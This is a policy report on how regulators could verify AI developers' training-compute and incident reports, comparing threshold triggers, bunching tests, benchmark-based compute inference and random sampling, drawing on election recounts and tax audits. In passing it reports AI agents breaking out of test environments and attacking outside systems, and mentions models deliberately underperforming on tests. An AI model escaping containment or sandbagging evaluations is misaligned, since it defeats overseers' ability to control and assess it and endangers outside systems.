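# Sampling and trigger design for verifying AI compute and incident reports

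## AI compute reports, incident reports and the choice of what to check

Laws in the European Union and several American states now require companies that build the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to report on their own work. Two kinds of report matter most. In a compute report, a developer or data centre states how much computing power went into training a model, or what its chips were doing. In an incident report, a developer tells an authority about a harmful or dangerous event involving its AI. In both cases, the party that files the report has the most to lose if its contents are unfavourable, so the authority has to decide whether to accept it without checking.

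Checking reports takes skilled staff, access to records and time, so an authority will examine only some reports, or some parts of them. The rule it uses to choose them is called a selection rule. Election officials, financial auditors, tax offices and nuclear inspectors have used such rules for decades and know a fair amount about what a partial check can and cannot prove. AI regulators are only starting. The hardest case they face is an error that cannot be found in any single report because it is spread in small pieces across many reports, sites or countries. The central problem is whether such errors can escape examination and which selection rules would catch them.

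### Training compute and FLOP

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. This total is easy to confuse with the speed that chip makers advertise, which is in FLOP per second. The thresholds in current law are totals, such as 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

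*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to estimate training compute, which it calls hardware-based and parameter-based. The hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of that speed they achieved. The parameter-based estimate multiplies the model's size by the amount of data it processed in training. Neither is exact, but they draw on different records, so a large gap between them is a reason to ask questions.

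Lawmakers settled on compute because it is a rough guide to what a model can do, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Compute also suits verification, because a third party such as a cloud company can see how heavily its chips were used without seeing the model. But it has become a rougher guide to capability. Erben and colleagues point out that gains once came mostly from a single long phase of initial training, while developers now get much of their improvement from later stages and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. They cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on those later stages.

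### What developers must report, to whom and when

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose a systemic risk, unless the provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact warrant it.

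The point at which a provider "knows" that a model will cross the compute threshold is debatable. Erben and colleagues reason that nobody commits that much money to chips without a plan, and put the point roughly one to three weeks before the main training phase begins. They propose that the notice include the training time, the number and type of chips, the expected chip utilization and the model's basic design, which is enough for someone else to redo the calculation. They also recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, arguing that the current one covers too many older models.

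Providers of general-purpose models below the threshold do not have to give notice, but Article 53 of the Act, with its Annex XI, still requires them to keep technical documentation that includes the compute used for training. They must give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Some open-source models are exempt.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company above the threshold is a "frontier developer". One that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

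SB 53 does not require developers to report how much compute they use. The transparency report they must publish with each new frontier model includes details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, but not its training FLOP. Developers determine for themselves whether a model passes the 10^26 FLOP threshold. A developer that estimates its largest model at 9×10^25 FLOP files nothing, so the state has no figure to check. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise on whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under them.

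SB 53 is more demanding on incidents. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", a narrow class of grave events, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large frontier developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public can also report incidents, a feature that the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) stressed when he signed the law.

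New York followed with its RAISE Act in December 2025 and Illinois with its SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Both use the 10^26 threshold and require incident reports. Illinois will require developers to report to both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty starts on 1 January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, as Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains, so a slow investigation delays the report.

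Few models are above 10^26 FLOP today. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a briefing for lawyers, quotes projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. An emergency agency might read every report from a handful of developers, but with 200 models it would have to choose which reports to check.

### Powers to check a report

Most of the new law covers the power to receive reports, which is separate from the power to check them. SB 53 contains a small rule for selecting which incident reports to review. The Office of Emergency Services "shall review" those from developers and "may review" those from the public. This review consists of reading the reports, because the Act gives the Office no right to enter a data centre, demand logs or question engineers. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists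 and researchers cannot compare them with what they know from other sources. They will see only anonymised totals, in a yearly report that starts in 2027.

California instead gives developers reasons to be honest. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General can sue large developers for civil penalties, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law also protects employees who work on safety incidents when they disclose violations. A developer that redacts parts of a published document must keep the full version for five years, which preserves it for any later check.

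The European Commission has broader powers. Article 91 of the AI Act, in its 2024 text, lets it demand a provider's documentation and further information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, and even access source code, if the documents are not enough to establish whether the provider complied or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. Such an evaluation provides good evidence of the model's capabilities but not of how many operations went into it. The cloud company that rented out the chips often holds the best independent record of compute, but Erben and colleagues found the legal authority to obtain it unclear.

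Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, each developer must pay for an independent audit every year, and the full report goes to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own published safety framework, and would recount training compute only if the framework made it relevant.

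California has instead started with the auditors. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The amendment history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the legislature dropped an earlier plan to create a standards commission. The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law from that date. The agency may investigate registered auditors and remove them from the registry, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

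Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said at the signing, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (Ramos, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*), but the two laws as they stand still allow it to. SB 813 states that nothing in it requires a developer to engage a verifier or undergo an audit (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). California will therefore have powers over auditors well before it can order an audit.

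That may change, because later in September Newsom told state agencies to speed up both laws and propose stronger ones, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems. He released the resulting recommendations on 18 November 2026. They would require independent verification throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed verifiers would get sufficient access to the models and would give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and more kinds of incident would count. They would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which would be a new type of compute report. These changes need legislation, and legislators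 can introduce bills from 7 December.

One recommendation is that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that companies no longer hire their own. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, as saying that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they can keep working with them. The same pressure could discourage auditors from asking for records that might be awkward for a laboratory. A fixed selection rule would prevent this because auditors would no longer choose which records to check.

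### Three ways a report can fail

People who discuss verifying reports often consider only one failure, in which the report exists and covers the right thing but gives a figure that is too low. The cause may be a mistake, a generous assumption about how busy the chips were, or a lie. An incident report can be wrong in the same way, for instance about the date of discovery. A checker finds a wrong figure by comparing it with something else. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both the hardware-based and the parameter-based estimate, so that a checker can make the first comparison on the day the report arrives.

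A developer may fail to report a training run because it is hiding the run, or because it counted the operations carelessly and concluded that the run was under the threshold. Engineers may notice an incident and never tell the people who file reports. An authority cannot find these omissions by examining the reports it has, so it needs a list of runs or incidents from another source. Erben and colleagues suggest several sources for undeclared training runs. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers, as banks must; regulators could keep a register of big computing clusters and their owners; analysts could infer a model's compute from its test scores; and employees could come forward.

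A report can also be accurate but cover the wrong things. Suppose a developer uses one large model to write the training data for a second, and reports only the operations that went into the second. Every log would match the reported figure, but whether that figure meets the legal requirement depends on what "cumulative" compute includes, which the AI Act leaves partly open. Erben and colleagues warn that any fixed definition gives developers a reason to design around it. Incident reports have the same weakness, because they depend on which events count. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes the bar in SB 53 as high, and advocates of stricter rules want it lowered so that more events like the 2026 break-ins count. More checking does not solve this problem, because it would only confirm that what was reported is accurate.

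Selection rules therefore mainly address wrong figures. They address missing reports only when the authority selects from a list that the developer did not write, such as a register of clusters. When a report is true but covers the wrong thing, the remedy is a better definition of what developers must report.

### Triggers, samples and jurisdictions

A trigger is a condition that sets off a check. The most obvious trigger for compute is closeness to a threshold. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a reported 9.8×10^24 would prompt a check, but a reported 10^23 would not. The margin is the smallest error that would change the result, and a margin trigger fires when the margin is small. Other triggers rely on signals from outside the report. Erben and colleagues would investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute, and a complaint from an employee can serve the same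 purpose. Triggers direct effort to where there is some reason for suspicion, but they leave everything else unexamined, including any error too small to meet the condition.

Random sampling lets an authority check records without first suspecting a problem. The authority takes a manifest, which is a complete list of the things it could check, and picks some of them at random. Each item on the list is a sampling unit, such as a whole report, a single training job, an hour of one chip's use or the transcript of one AI session. A developer cannot tidy up the chosen records beforehand if it does not know which they will be. A random sample also supports conclusions about the units the authority did not check, which a search prompted by suspicion cannot do. However, a sample can miss an error that affects only a few units, and it will always miss an error in a unit that is not on the manifest.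 Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 prescribes random sampling of developers' records.

Jurisdiction limits what gets checked, even though nobody designed it as a selection rule. In a jurisdiction-bound review, an authority can check only what lies within its territory or legal power. A duty to report can extend much further than the power to inspect a machine room. On Mondaq's reading, the California, New York and Illinois laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever it is based. A developer that trains one model in data centres in three countries may owe reports to several authorities, none of which can examine more than the part within its own jurisdiction. For this reason, Erben and colleagues think most methods of verifying compute would need international coordination.

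### An example in numbers

An invented example with round numbers helps compare these rules. A developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days and declares 1,000 training jobs of equal size, all for one model. A job is a block of work that the cluster's scheduling software starts and stops as a unit. The declared total is 8×10^24 FLOP, or 8×10^21 per job, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At that total, the developer does not have to notify the Commission, and the AI Office would see the figure only if it requested the developer's documentation.

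The margin is 2×10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the declared total. Because the presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, an error in the declaration matters only if more than this margin is missing. An inspector who finds that a few jobs were 1% larger than declared has found an error, but not one that changes what the developer has to do.

That is a large amount of compute to omit, but the chips could have performed it. Over 30 days, the declared total is about 3.1×10^14 operations per second for each chip. If the chip's top speed is 10^15 operations per second, the developer is claiming to have used 31% of it. Reaching 10^25 FLOP with the same chips in the same month would have required 39%. Someone who knows only the number of chips and the dates cannot tell whether the chips ran at 31% or 39%.

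The missing 2×10^24 FLOP could have been left out in several ways. The developer might have omitted 250 jobs of the usual size from its list. It might have listed every job but declared 250 of them at half their true size. Or each of the 1,000 jobs might have taken 10^22 FLOP instead of the declared 8×10^21, so that every entry is too low by the same amount and none stands out. The true total is 10^25 FLOP in all three cases, but a selection rule that readily finds the halved jobs cannot select the omitted ones, and may not flag the evenly understated ones.

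## Checks triggered by closeness to a threshold

The best-known margin trigger is for automatic recounts in American elections, where the margin is the gap between the top two candidates, usually measured as a share of the vote. Officials can apply such a rule without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and an AI regulator could write a similar one for compute reports. The long record of recounts supports using the rule in elections but gives little reason to trust it for AI.

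### Automatic recounts and their record

Twenty-seven states, plus Washington, DC, recount automatically when a result is very close, according to *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2025* (Otis and Williams, 2026), a study for the electoral reform group FairVote. Seven of the 27 do so only after an exact tie. Greene (2026), in *How Do Election Recounts Work—and How Often Do They Change Results?*, counts 26 states with automatic recounts and says 41 states allow recounts on request.

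A margin of 0.5% is a common trigger for election recounts. *State Election Canvassing Timeframes and Recount Thresholds* (2022), a summary from the National Association of Secretaries of State, lists it for Alabama, Arizona, Colorado and Kentucky, among others. Hawaii recounts when the margin is within 0.25% or 100 votes, whichever is greater. Florida recounts all ballots by machine if the margin is 0.5% or less. If the margin is then 0.25% or less, people examine the ballots on which the machines found too many votes or none.

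Full recounts are rare and seldom change the result. Otis and Williams found 37 in 7,437 statewide general elections between 2000 and 2025, or one in 201. The average recount changed the margin by 536 votes, or 0.03%, and recounts widened the winner's lead more often than they narrowed it. Only three reversed the result, and in each, the initial lead was 0.06% or less.

| Race | Lead in the first count | Opponent's lead after the recount | Shift |
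|---|---|---|---|
| Washington governor, 2004 | 261 votes | 129 votes | 390 votes |
| Vermont auditor, 2006 | 137 votes | 102 votes | 239 votes |
| Minnesota US senator, 2008 | 215 votes | 225 votes | 440 votes |

The other 34 recounts had a median margin of 0.18%, so most had little chance of changing the outcome. Otis and Williams therefore recommend an automatic recount only when the margin is within 0.1%. Arizona, by contrast, raised its trigger from 0.1% to 0.5%. According to FairVote's *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2023*, an earlier edition of the same study, the change led to two statewide recounts in 2022 that the old rule would not have required, and neither reversed the result. *Recounts Provide Reassurance, Rarely Reversal*, an article from the National Conference of State Legislatures, likewise warned that a trigger set too high might mostly waste resources.

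### The argument for a margin trigger

The case for recounting only close races has three stated premises and a conclusion:

1. Small errors occur in almost every count.
2. An error changes the result only if it is at least as large as the margin.
3. Checks cost time and money, so officials cannot check everything thoroughly.
4. Officials should therefore check the results with the smallest margins.

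The recount record supports the first premise. In the 36 recounts that the earlier FairVote study covered, 78% of candidates and ballot positions ended with more votes than in the first count, often because people could read ballots that the machines could not. The second premise follows from arithmetic. Recounts can be expensive. A Colorado candidate who had lost by 14 percentage points paid $256,000 for a statewide recount and gained 13 votes.

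The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the reported margin is close to the true one. Let *m* be the reported margin, *e* the amount by which the count overstates the winner's lead, and *T* the width of the trigger. The result is wrong when *e* is greater than *m*, and officials recount when *m* is no greater than *T*. The trigger therefore misses a wrong result when *e* > *m* > *T*. It is certain to catch every wrong result only if *e* never exceeds *T*.

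The average recount shift of 0.03% is far below a 0.5% trigger, but that average comes from elections that were recounted, mostly because they were close. A large miscount can produce a wide false margin, in which case there is no automatic recount and the error is left out of the average. The figures for close races therefore cannot show how often large errors happen.

Checks that took place despite a wide margin provide better evidence. Examples include the Colorado recount and the recount in Maricopa County, Arizona, which supporters of Donald Trump paid for after the 2020 election and which raised Joe Biden's lead there by 360 votes. FairVote calls such recounts frivolous, but they test the missing premise, and in these cases it held. FairVote itself considers most results beyond realistic dispute only when there are no real signs of systematic fraud or error.

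Post-election audits check ballots however wide the margin appears to be, because large errors do occur. Verified Voting's *Post Election Audits*, a guide from a group that promotes election security, describes a 2006 primary for county recorder in Pottawattamie County, Iowa, in which misprogrammed scanners reported the wrong winner. A hand count showed that the incumbent had won easily. In Napa County, California, in 2004, a routine hand count of 1% of the vote revealed that the scanners were missing the ink of common gel pens. A recount recovered almost 6,700 votes and changed no outcomes, but a fault of that kind is no smaller in a lopsided race. The margin can still help set the sample size, as it does in risk-limiting audits.

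A trigger is also useless if there is nothing to examine once it fires. In the 2006 election in Florida's 13th congressional district, the reported margin was 369 votes, and voting machines in one county recorded no choice in that race for about 18,000 voters. The machines kept no paper record, so nobody could establish what those voters had intended.

### A trigger band below 10^25 FLOP

Suppose the EU's AI Office reviewed every declared total from 9×10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. One developer trains a model with 9.5×10^24 FLOP and declares exactly that, so the Office reviews the report and finds nothing wrong. Another developer uses 2×10^25 FLOP and declares 5×10^24. It has left out three quarters of its compute and should have notified the Commission, but its declared total is too far below the threshold to trigger a review.

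The missing premise fails for compute reports because the developer can choose how far off its count is. In an American election, the people who count the votes are not supposed to gain from the result, and the two parties watch each other. WHIO-TV's *Montgomery County Board of Elections completes recount of razor-close house race* (2026) reported that Democrats and Republicans both served on the counting teams when the Ohio county recounted a close statehouse race after the 2026 midterms. A developer counts its own compute and benefits from a low total, and no rival watches the count.

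A margin trigger gives a dishonest developer a reason to tell a bigger lie, because declaring 9.8×10^24 brings a review and declaring 5×10^24 does not. The Office could lower the bottom of the band to 4×10^24, but a developer that knew this would declare 3.9×10^24. The main limit on such a lie is that a very low total would look implausible beside the number of chips and the length of the training run. A developer only slightly over the threshold does not need to lie much. The invented developer with 1,000 training jobs declared 8×10^24 when its true total was 10^25, which would also put it below the original band.

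The band is also too narrow to catch honest mistakes. Erben and colleagues note that hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of the same training run, both accepted methods, can differ by up to a factor of two. The band from 9×10^24 to 10^25 covers a difference of about 10%, and it would have to begin at 5×10^24 to cover that disagreement. By comparison, a recount trigger of 0.5% is about 17 times the average shift in a recount.

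A narrow band could still help with questions of definition. A developer just under the threshold has the most reason to leave out doubtful items, such as the compute used to generate training data, and a review could settle whether those items count. But the authority needs a compute total before it can apply the rule, and developers below the threshold do not routinely report one, whereas every election produces a public margin.

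### Checking the reports that favour the developer

Economists have a different way to decide which reports to check, based on the theory of costly state verification. In this theory, one party knows a fact that the other can learn only by paying for a check. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked what contract two such parties would sign, partly to explain why closely held firms borrow through simple debt instead of promising payments that depend on how well they do.

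For example, a borrower owes a lender 100, and only the borrower knows how much the business earned. If the lender accepted smaller payments without checking, the borrower would always report whatever earnings led to the smallest one. All unchecked reports must therefore lead to the same payment, here 100, and the lender must check any report that leads to less. The lender checks a borrower who claims to have earned 99 or 10, but not one who pays the full 100, whether the business earned 101 or 1,000. The check depends on whether the borrower would gain from being believed, not on how close the reported earnings are to 100.

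Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde applied the idea to income tax in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework* (1985). They compared random audits with a cutoff rule, under which the tax office audits everyone who reports less than a set income, and found that the cutoff did at least as well. In a second model, published in 1986, the tax office could not commit to a rule in advance, but the chance of an audit still fell as reported income rose.

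For compute, the favourable reports are those below the threshold. A developer that declares more than 10^25 FLOP takes on extra duties, so it has little reason to overstate its compute, and the authority can usually accept its word. A developer that declares less avoids those duties, whether it declares 5×10^24 or 9.5×10^24, so under the theory the authority has equal reason to check either figure.

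This result depends on several assumptions, and AI reporting breaks most of them:

- **The check reveals the truth.** In Townsend's model, a party that pays the verification cost learns the fact. An authority that compares a developer's documents with one another may learn only that they agree. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot detect fraudulent reporting, and that direct verification would require access to the hardware.
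- **The verifier commits itself in advance.** If the rule works, developers tell the truth and the checks find nothing. After a few years of clean reviews, an office short of staff would be tempted to stop, and developers could see that coming.
- **Everyone files a report.** A developer that hides a training run gains as much as one that understates it, without giving the authority anything to check. With incidents, the most favourable report is usually silence.
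- **The party that reports knows the true figure.** A developer may simply miscount, and the threat of a check does not prevent a mistake that nobody has noticed.

Checking every favourable report would also be expensive, because most AI models are below the threshold and the authority would have to check most of the industry. Fines can reduce the number of checks needed. Let *G* be what a developer gains by avoiding its duties, *F* the fine, and *p* the chance of a check that exposes the lie and takes away the gain. A developer gains nothing on average by lying if *p*(*G* + *F*) is at least *G*. With a fine nine times the gain, a one-in-ten chance of exposure is enough. An authority could then check a random sample of the declarations below the threshold, provided that its checks are good enough to expose a lie and it can collect the fine.

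### Bunching just under the threshold

An authority can also check all the declared totals together for signs that developers adjust their figures to stay below 10^25 FLOP. If they do, there should be more reports than expected just under that number and fewer just over it, a pattern economists call bunching. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010), Emmanuel Saez found that incomes reported on American tax returns clustered around the point where a tax credit for low earners reaches its maximum, but only among the self-employed. Employers report their workers' wages to the tax office, while the self-employed report their own income, much as AI developers report their own compute.

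To run the test, the authority uses the number of reports on either side of a narrow band to estimate how many should fall inside it, then compares that estimate with the actual number. Suppose developers declare 60 models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 2.7 of them should fall between 9×10^24 and 10^25. Finding nine or more there would be good evidence of bunching, because that would happen by chance less than once in 500 times. Five or more would be little evidence, since chance alone would produce that result about once in seven times. With so few large models, the test could detect only blatant bunching.

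A developer may legally stop training at 9.5×10^24 FLOP to avoid the extra duties, so bunching does not prove lying. The test also cannot identify which developers in the cluster were dishonest. It misses a developer that used 2×10^25 FLOP but declared 5×10^24, because that report is among many others far from the threshold. If the authority already reviews everything above 9×10^24, it should look for a second cluster just below that figure, where developers trying to avoid the review would fall.

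### Inferring compute from performance

The model from the developer that declared 5×10^24 may perform better than that much compute would predict. Erben and colleagues propose using such mismatches for spot checks on models that are clearly below the threshold. As a model's size, training data and compute grow, its error on unseen text falls smoothly, and that error predicts its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. An inspector could therefore use the scores to estimate the compute, without asking the developer for anything confidential.

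Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a formula that shows how this might work. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and found that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is the model's capability, *F* is its training compute in FLOP, and log is the natural logarithm. The slope *k* is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and *b* represents the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. An inspector who knows *C*, *k* and *b* can solve for *F*.

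The difficulty is that *b* keeps rising because of algorithmic progress. Developers find better methods and data, so they need less compute to reach the same capability. With the central estimates from Ho and colleagues, *k* is 0.168 and *b* rises by about 0.3 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A developer that used four times its declared compute would score about 0.23 points higher than its declaration implies, but ordinary progress adds that much in about nine months. The inspector would have trouble telling a dishonest developer from an honest one that was nine months ahead of the field.

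This inference can be badly wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.56 points higher than its earlier GPT-4.5 on this scale, which would have required about 28 times as much compute if *b* had stayed the same. But GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stages after the long initial phase. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the initial training compute.

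An inspector could correct for algorithmic progress if its speed were known, but estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a gain of two- to sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues' sixfold figure has a range from no gain to fiftyfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess was about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between two- and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 16- to 60-fold for developers catching up with a capability that others have already reached.

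That uncertainty is enough to protect the dishonest developer. Suppose it used 2×10^25 FLOP, declared 5×10^24, and had methods ten times as efficient as those of a year earlier. Its model would perform like a year-old model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP. An inspector who allowed for an efficiency gain of between twofold and fiftyfold would estimate a total between 4×10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the false declaration. If the inspector's best guess was a tenfold gain, the estimate would be 2×10^25 FLOP, four times what the developer declared. That discrepancy would justify asking for the logs, but it would not prove the declaration false.

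No single correction would suit all models either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. Over about a decade, they might be only 20-fold for a model with 10^16 FLOP, while the paper's overall estimate is about 3,360-fold. An inspector who calibrated the method on small models could badly misjudge a large one. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can also mislead an inspector. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. A developer could also deliberately make its model do badly on the tests, although one that wants customers has good reason not to.

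The inference still has an advantage over a margin trigger as a way of choosing whom to check, because it does not depend on the declared total being near the threshold. A developer therefore cannot escape it just by declaring less. False alarms would mostly involve unusually efficient developers, who could clear themselves by showing their records.

The inspector could get a better estimate by comparing a model with smaller ones that the same developer trained in the same way. Within such a family *b* is roughly constant, so progress elsewhere in the field doesn't affect the estimate. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* this way from three families of Meta's Llama models and got values from 0.12 to 0.20. At those values, if a developer used four times its declared compute, its large model would be 0.17 to 0.28 points above the line through the smaller ones. The developer would also supply the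 figures for the smaller models, so it could still hide the lie, but it would have to falsify the figures for the whole family consistently.

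## Random samples and how large they must be

A developer can avoid a trigger by declaring a figure that doesn't set it off, but a random draw can select any unit on the manifest. The inspector can also calculate beforehand how likely a sample is to catch an error of a given extent, and the calculation is the same for ballots, invoices and training jobs.

### The chance of finding at least one error

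Suppose a manifest lists *N* units, *k* of them wrong, and an inspector draws *n* at random without taking any unit twice. The inspector finds nothing only if all *n* come from the *N* − *k* correct units. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Of the C(*N*, *n*) possible samples, C(*N* − *k*, *n*) contain no wrong unit, so the detection probability is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

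If the sample is a small part of the manifest, every draw has roughly the same chance, *k*/*N*, of hitting a wrong unit. A simpler formula then comes close:

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*

The invented developer declared 1,000 training jobs. If 100 of them are misdeclared, each random check has about a 90% chance of missing them, so 22 checks give about a 90% chance of catching at least one, and 44 checks give about 99%. If only one job is misdeclared, 60 checks have a 6% chance of finding it, and the inspector would need 900 checks to reach 90%. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for a 90% chance is about 2.3 divided by the share of units that are wrong.

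If 22 checks find nothing, the inspector has good evidence that fewer than 100 jobs are misdeclared, but a developer with 30 misdeclared jobs would still pass about half the time.

The sample size depends on a judgement about how much one unit, here a job, can hide before somebody notices. The invented developer had to hide 2×10^24 FLOP to stay at its declared total. If it declared jobs at half their true size, it would need to misdeclare 250 of them, and eight checks would give the inspector a 90% chance of finding one. If it declared jobs at a tenth of their true size, it would need to misdeclare only 28, and the inspector would need 78 checks for the same chance. A single job hiding the whole amount would have to be 251 times its declared size, which should be obvious without any sampling.

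An inspector who finds a wrong job still has to estimate how much compute is missing overall. Financial auditors estimate such totals by scaling up the error in their sample. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of listed American companies, gives the example of 50 items drawn from 1,000. If those 50 are overstated by $3,000 in total, the auditor projects an overstatement of $60,000. In the same way, a total shortfall of 10^23 FLOP in a sample of 50 of the 1,000 jobs would project to 2×10^24 FLOP, the developer's entire margin. The estimate is rough when a few jobs account for most of the error. Risk-limiting audits provide rules for when to keep sampling.

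### Why a fixed percentage is the wrong rule

Lawmakers who want random checks tend to write a percentage into the law. Connecticut, for example, adopted a law in 2007 that required audits of 10% of voting districts in many elections. In *Percentage-based versus SAFE Vote Tabulation Auditing*, McCarthy, Stanislevic and colleagues (2007) showed that a fixed percentage finds miscounts less reliably in small jurisdictions. They compared a 10% sample with a sample of 60 precincts, assuming that 8% of precincts had miscounts. The sample of 60 had at least a 99% chance of finding a miscount, however many precincts there were. The 10% sample had less than a 60% chance in a jurisdiction with 100 precincts, where it covered only ten. With 1,000 precincts it covered 100, but was only slightly more likely to find a miscount than the sample of 60.

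The detection formula explains the result. What matters is the number of draws and the share of units that are wrong, while the share of units drawn hardly matters unless it is large. Stanislevic (2006), in *Random Auditing of E-Voting Systems*, had already compared a 2% audit across three sizes of race. With 4% of precincts corrupt, the formula gives these results for them:

| Race | Precincts | Precincts in a 2% audit | Chance of finding a corrupt one | Precincts needed for about 99% |
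|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate | 5,800 | 116 | 99% | 116 |
| US House | 400 | 8 | 28% | 100 |
| Local | 100 | 2 | 8% | 68 |

If an AI regulator checked 5% of every developer's training jobs, it would check too few jobs at small developers and more than necessary at large ones. A developer with 40 jobs would face two checks, which would have only a 19% chance of finding an error if four of the jobs (10%) were wrong. A developer with 100,000 jobs would face 5,000 checks, although 44 would give a 99% chance of finding an error at the same error rate. If developers decide what counts as a job, they could also reduce the number of checks by merging small jobs into larger ones.

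A fixed number of precincts does not suit every election either. Sixty is too few when miscounts in less than 8% of precincts could change the winner. McCarthy and colleagues propose basing the sample size on the margin of victory. They assume that an error of more than 20 percentage points in one precinct would look suspicious anyway, calculate the fewest precincts in which errors up to that size could reverse the result, and choose a sample with a 99% chance of including at least one of those precincts. With a five-point margin, the sample never exceeds 70 precincts. With a 0.9-point margin in a district of 500 precincts, it is almost 300, and a 10% audit has only about a 41% chance of catching an error that changed the winner.

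Those figures account for differences in precinct size, which make errors easier to hide. In Ohio's fifth congressional district in 2004, the smallest precinct had 132 votes and the largest had 1,637. The 55 largest of its 640 precincts held 15% of the vote. If all the precincts had been the same size, it would have taken 96 to hold that share. An inspector who assumed equal sizes would draw too small a sample to catch errors placed in the big precincts.

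AI training jobs probably vary far more in size than precincts do, since one long initial run often accounts for most of a model's compute. The invented example, with its thousand equal jobs, is therefore a simplification. In practice, an inspector should check all of the largest jobs, as the PCAOB advises for items that could each contain an unacceptable error, and then sample the rest.

Some proposed election laws tried to improve the percentage rule by adding tiers, such as auditing 10% of precincts for a margin below 1% and 5% for a margin between 1% and 2%. McCarthy and colleagues found that in a 500-precinct race, moving the reported margin from just under 1% to exactly 1% would lower the chance of detection from about 75% to less than 50%. Someone who could alter a few votes could therefore halve the number of precincts audited. Taking larger samples from AI developers near a threshold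 would have the same weakness.

### Choosing the sampling unit

An AI regulator would receive too few reports for sampling them to help. If 30 models are above 10^26 FLOP by 2027, as in the projection quoted earlier, and one of the 30 reports is false, the regulator would have to check 27 to have a 90% chance of finding it, so it might as well check them all. Random sampling is useful for checking the company records behind each report, which number in the thousands or millions.

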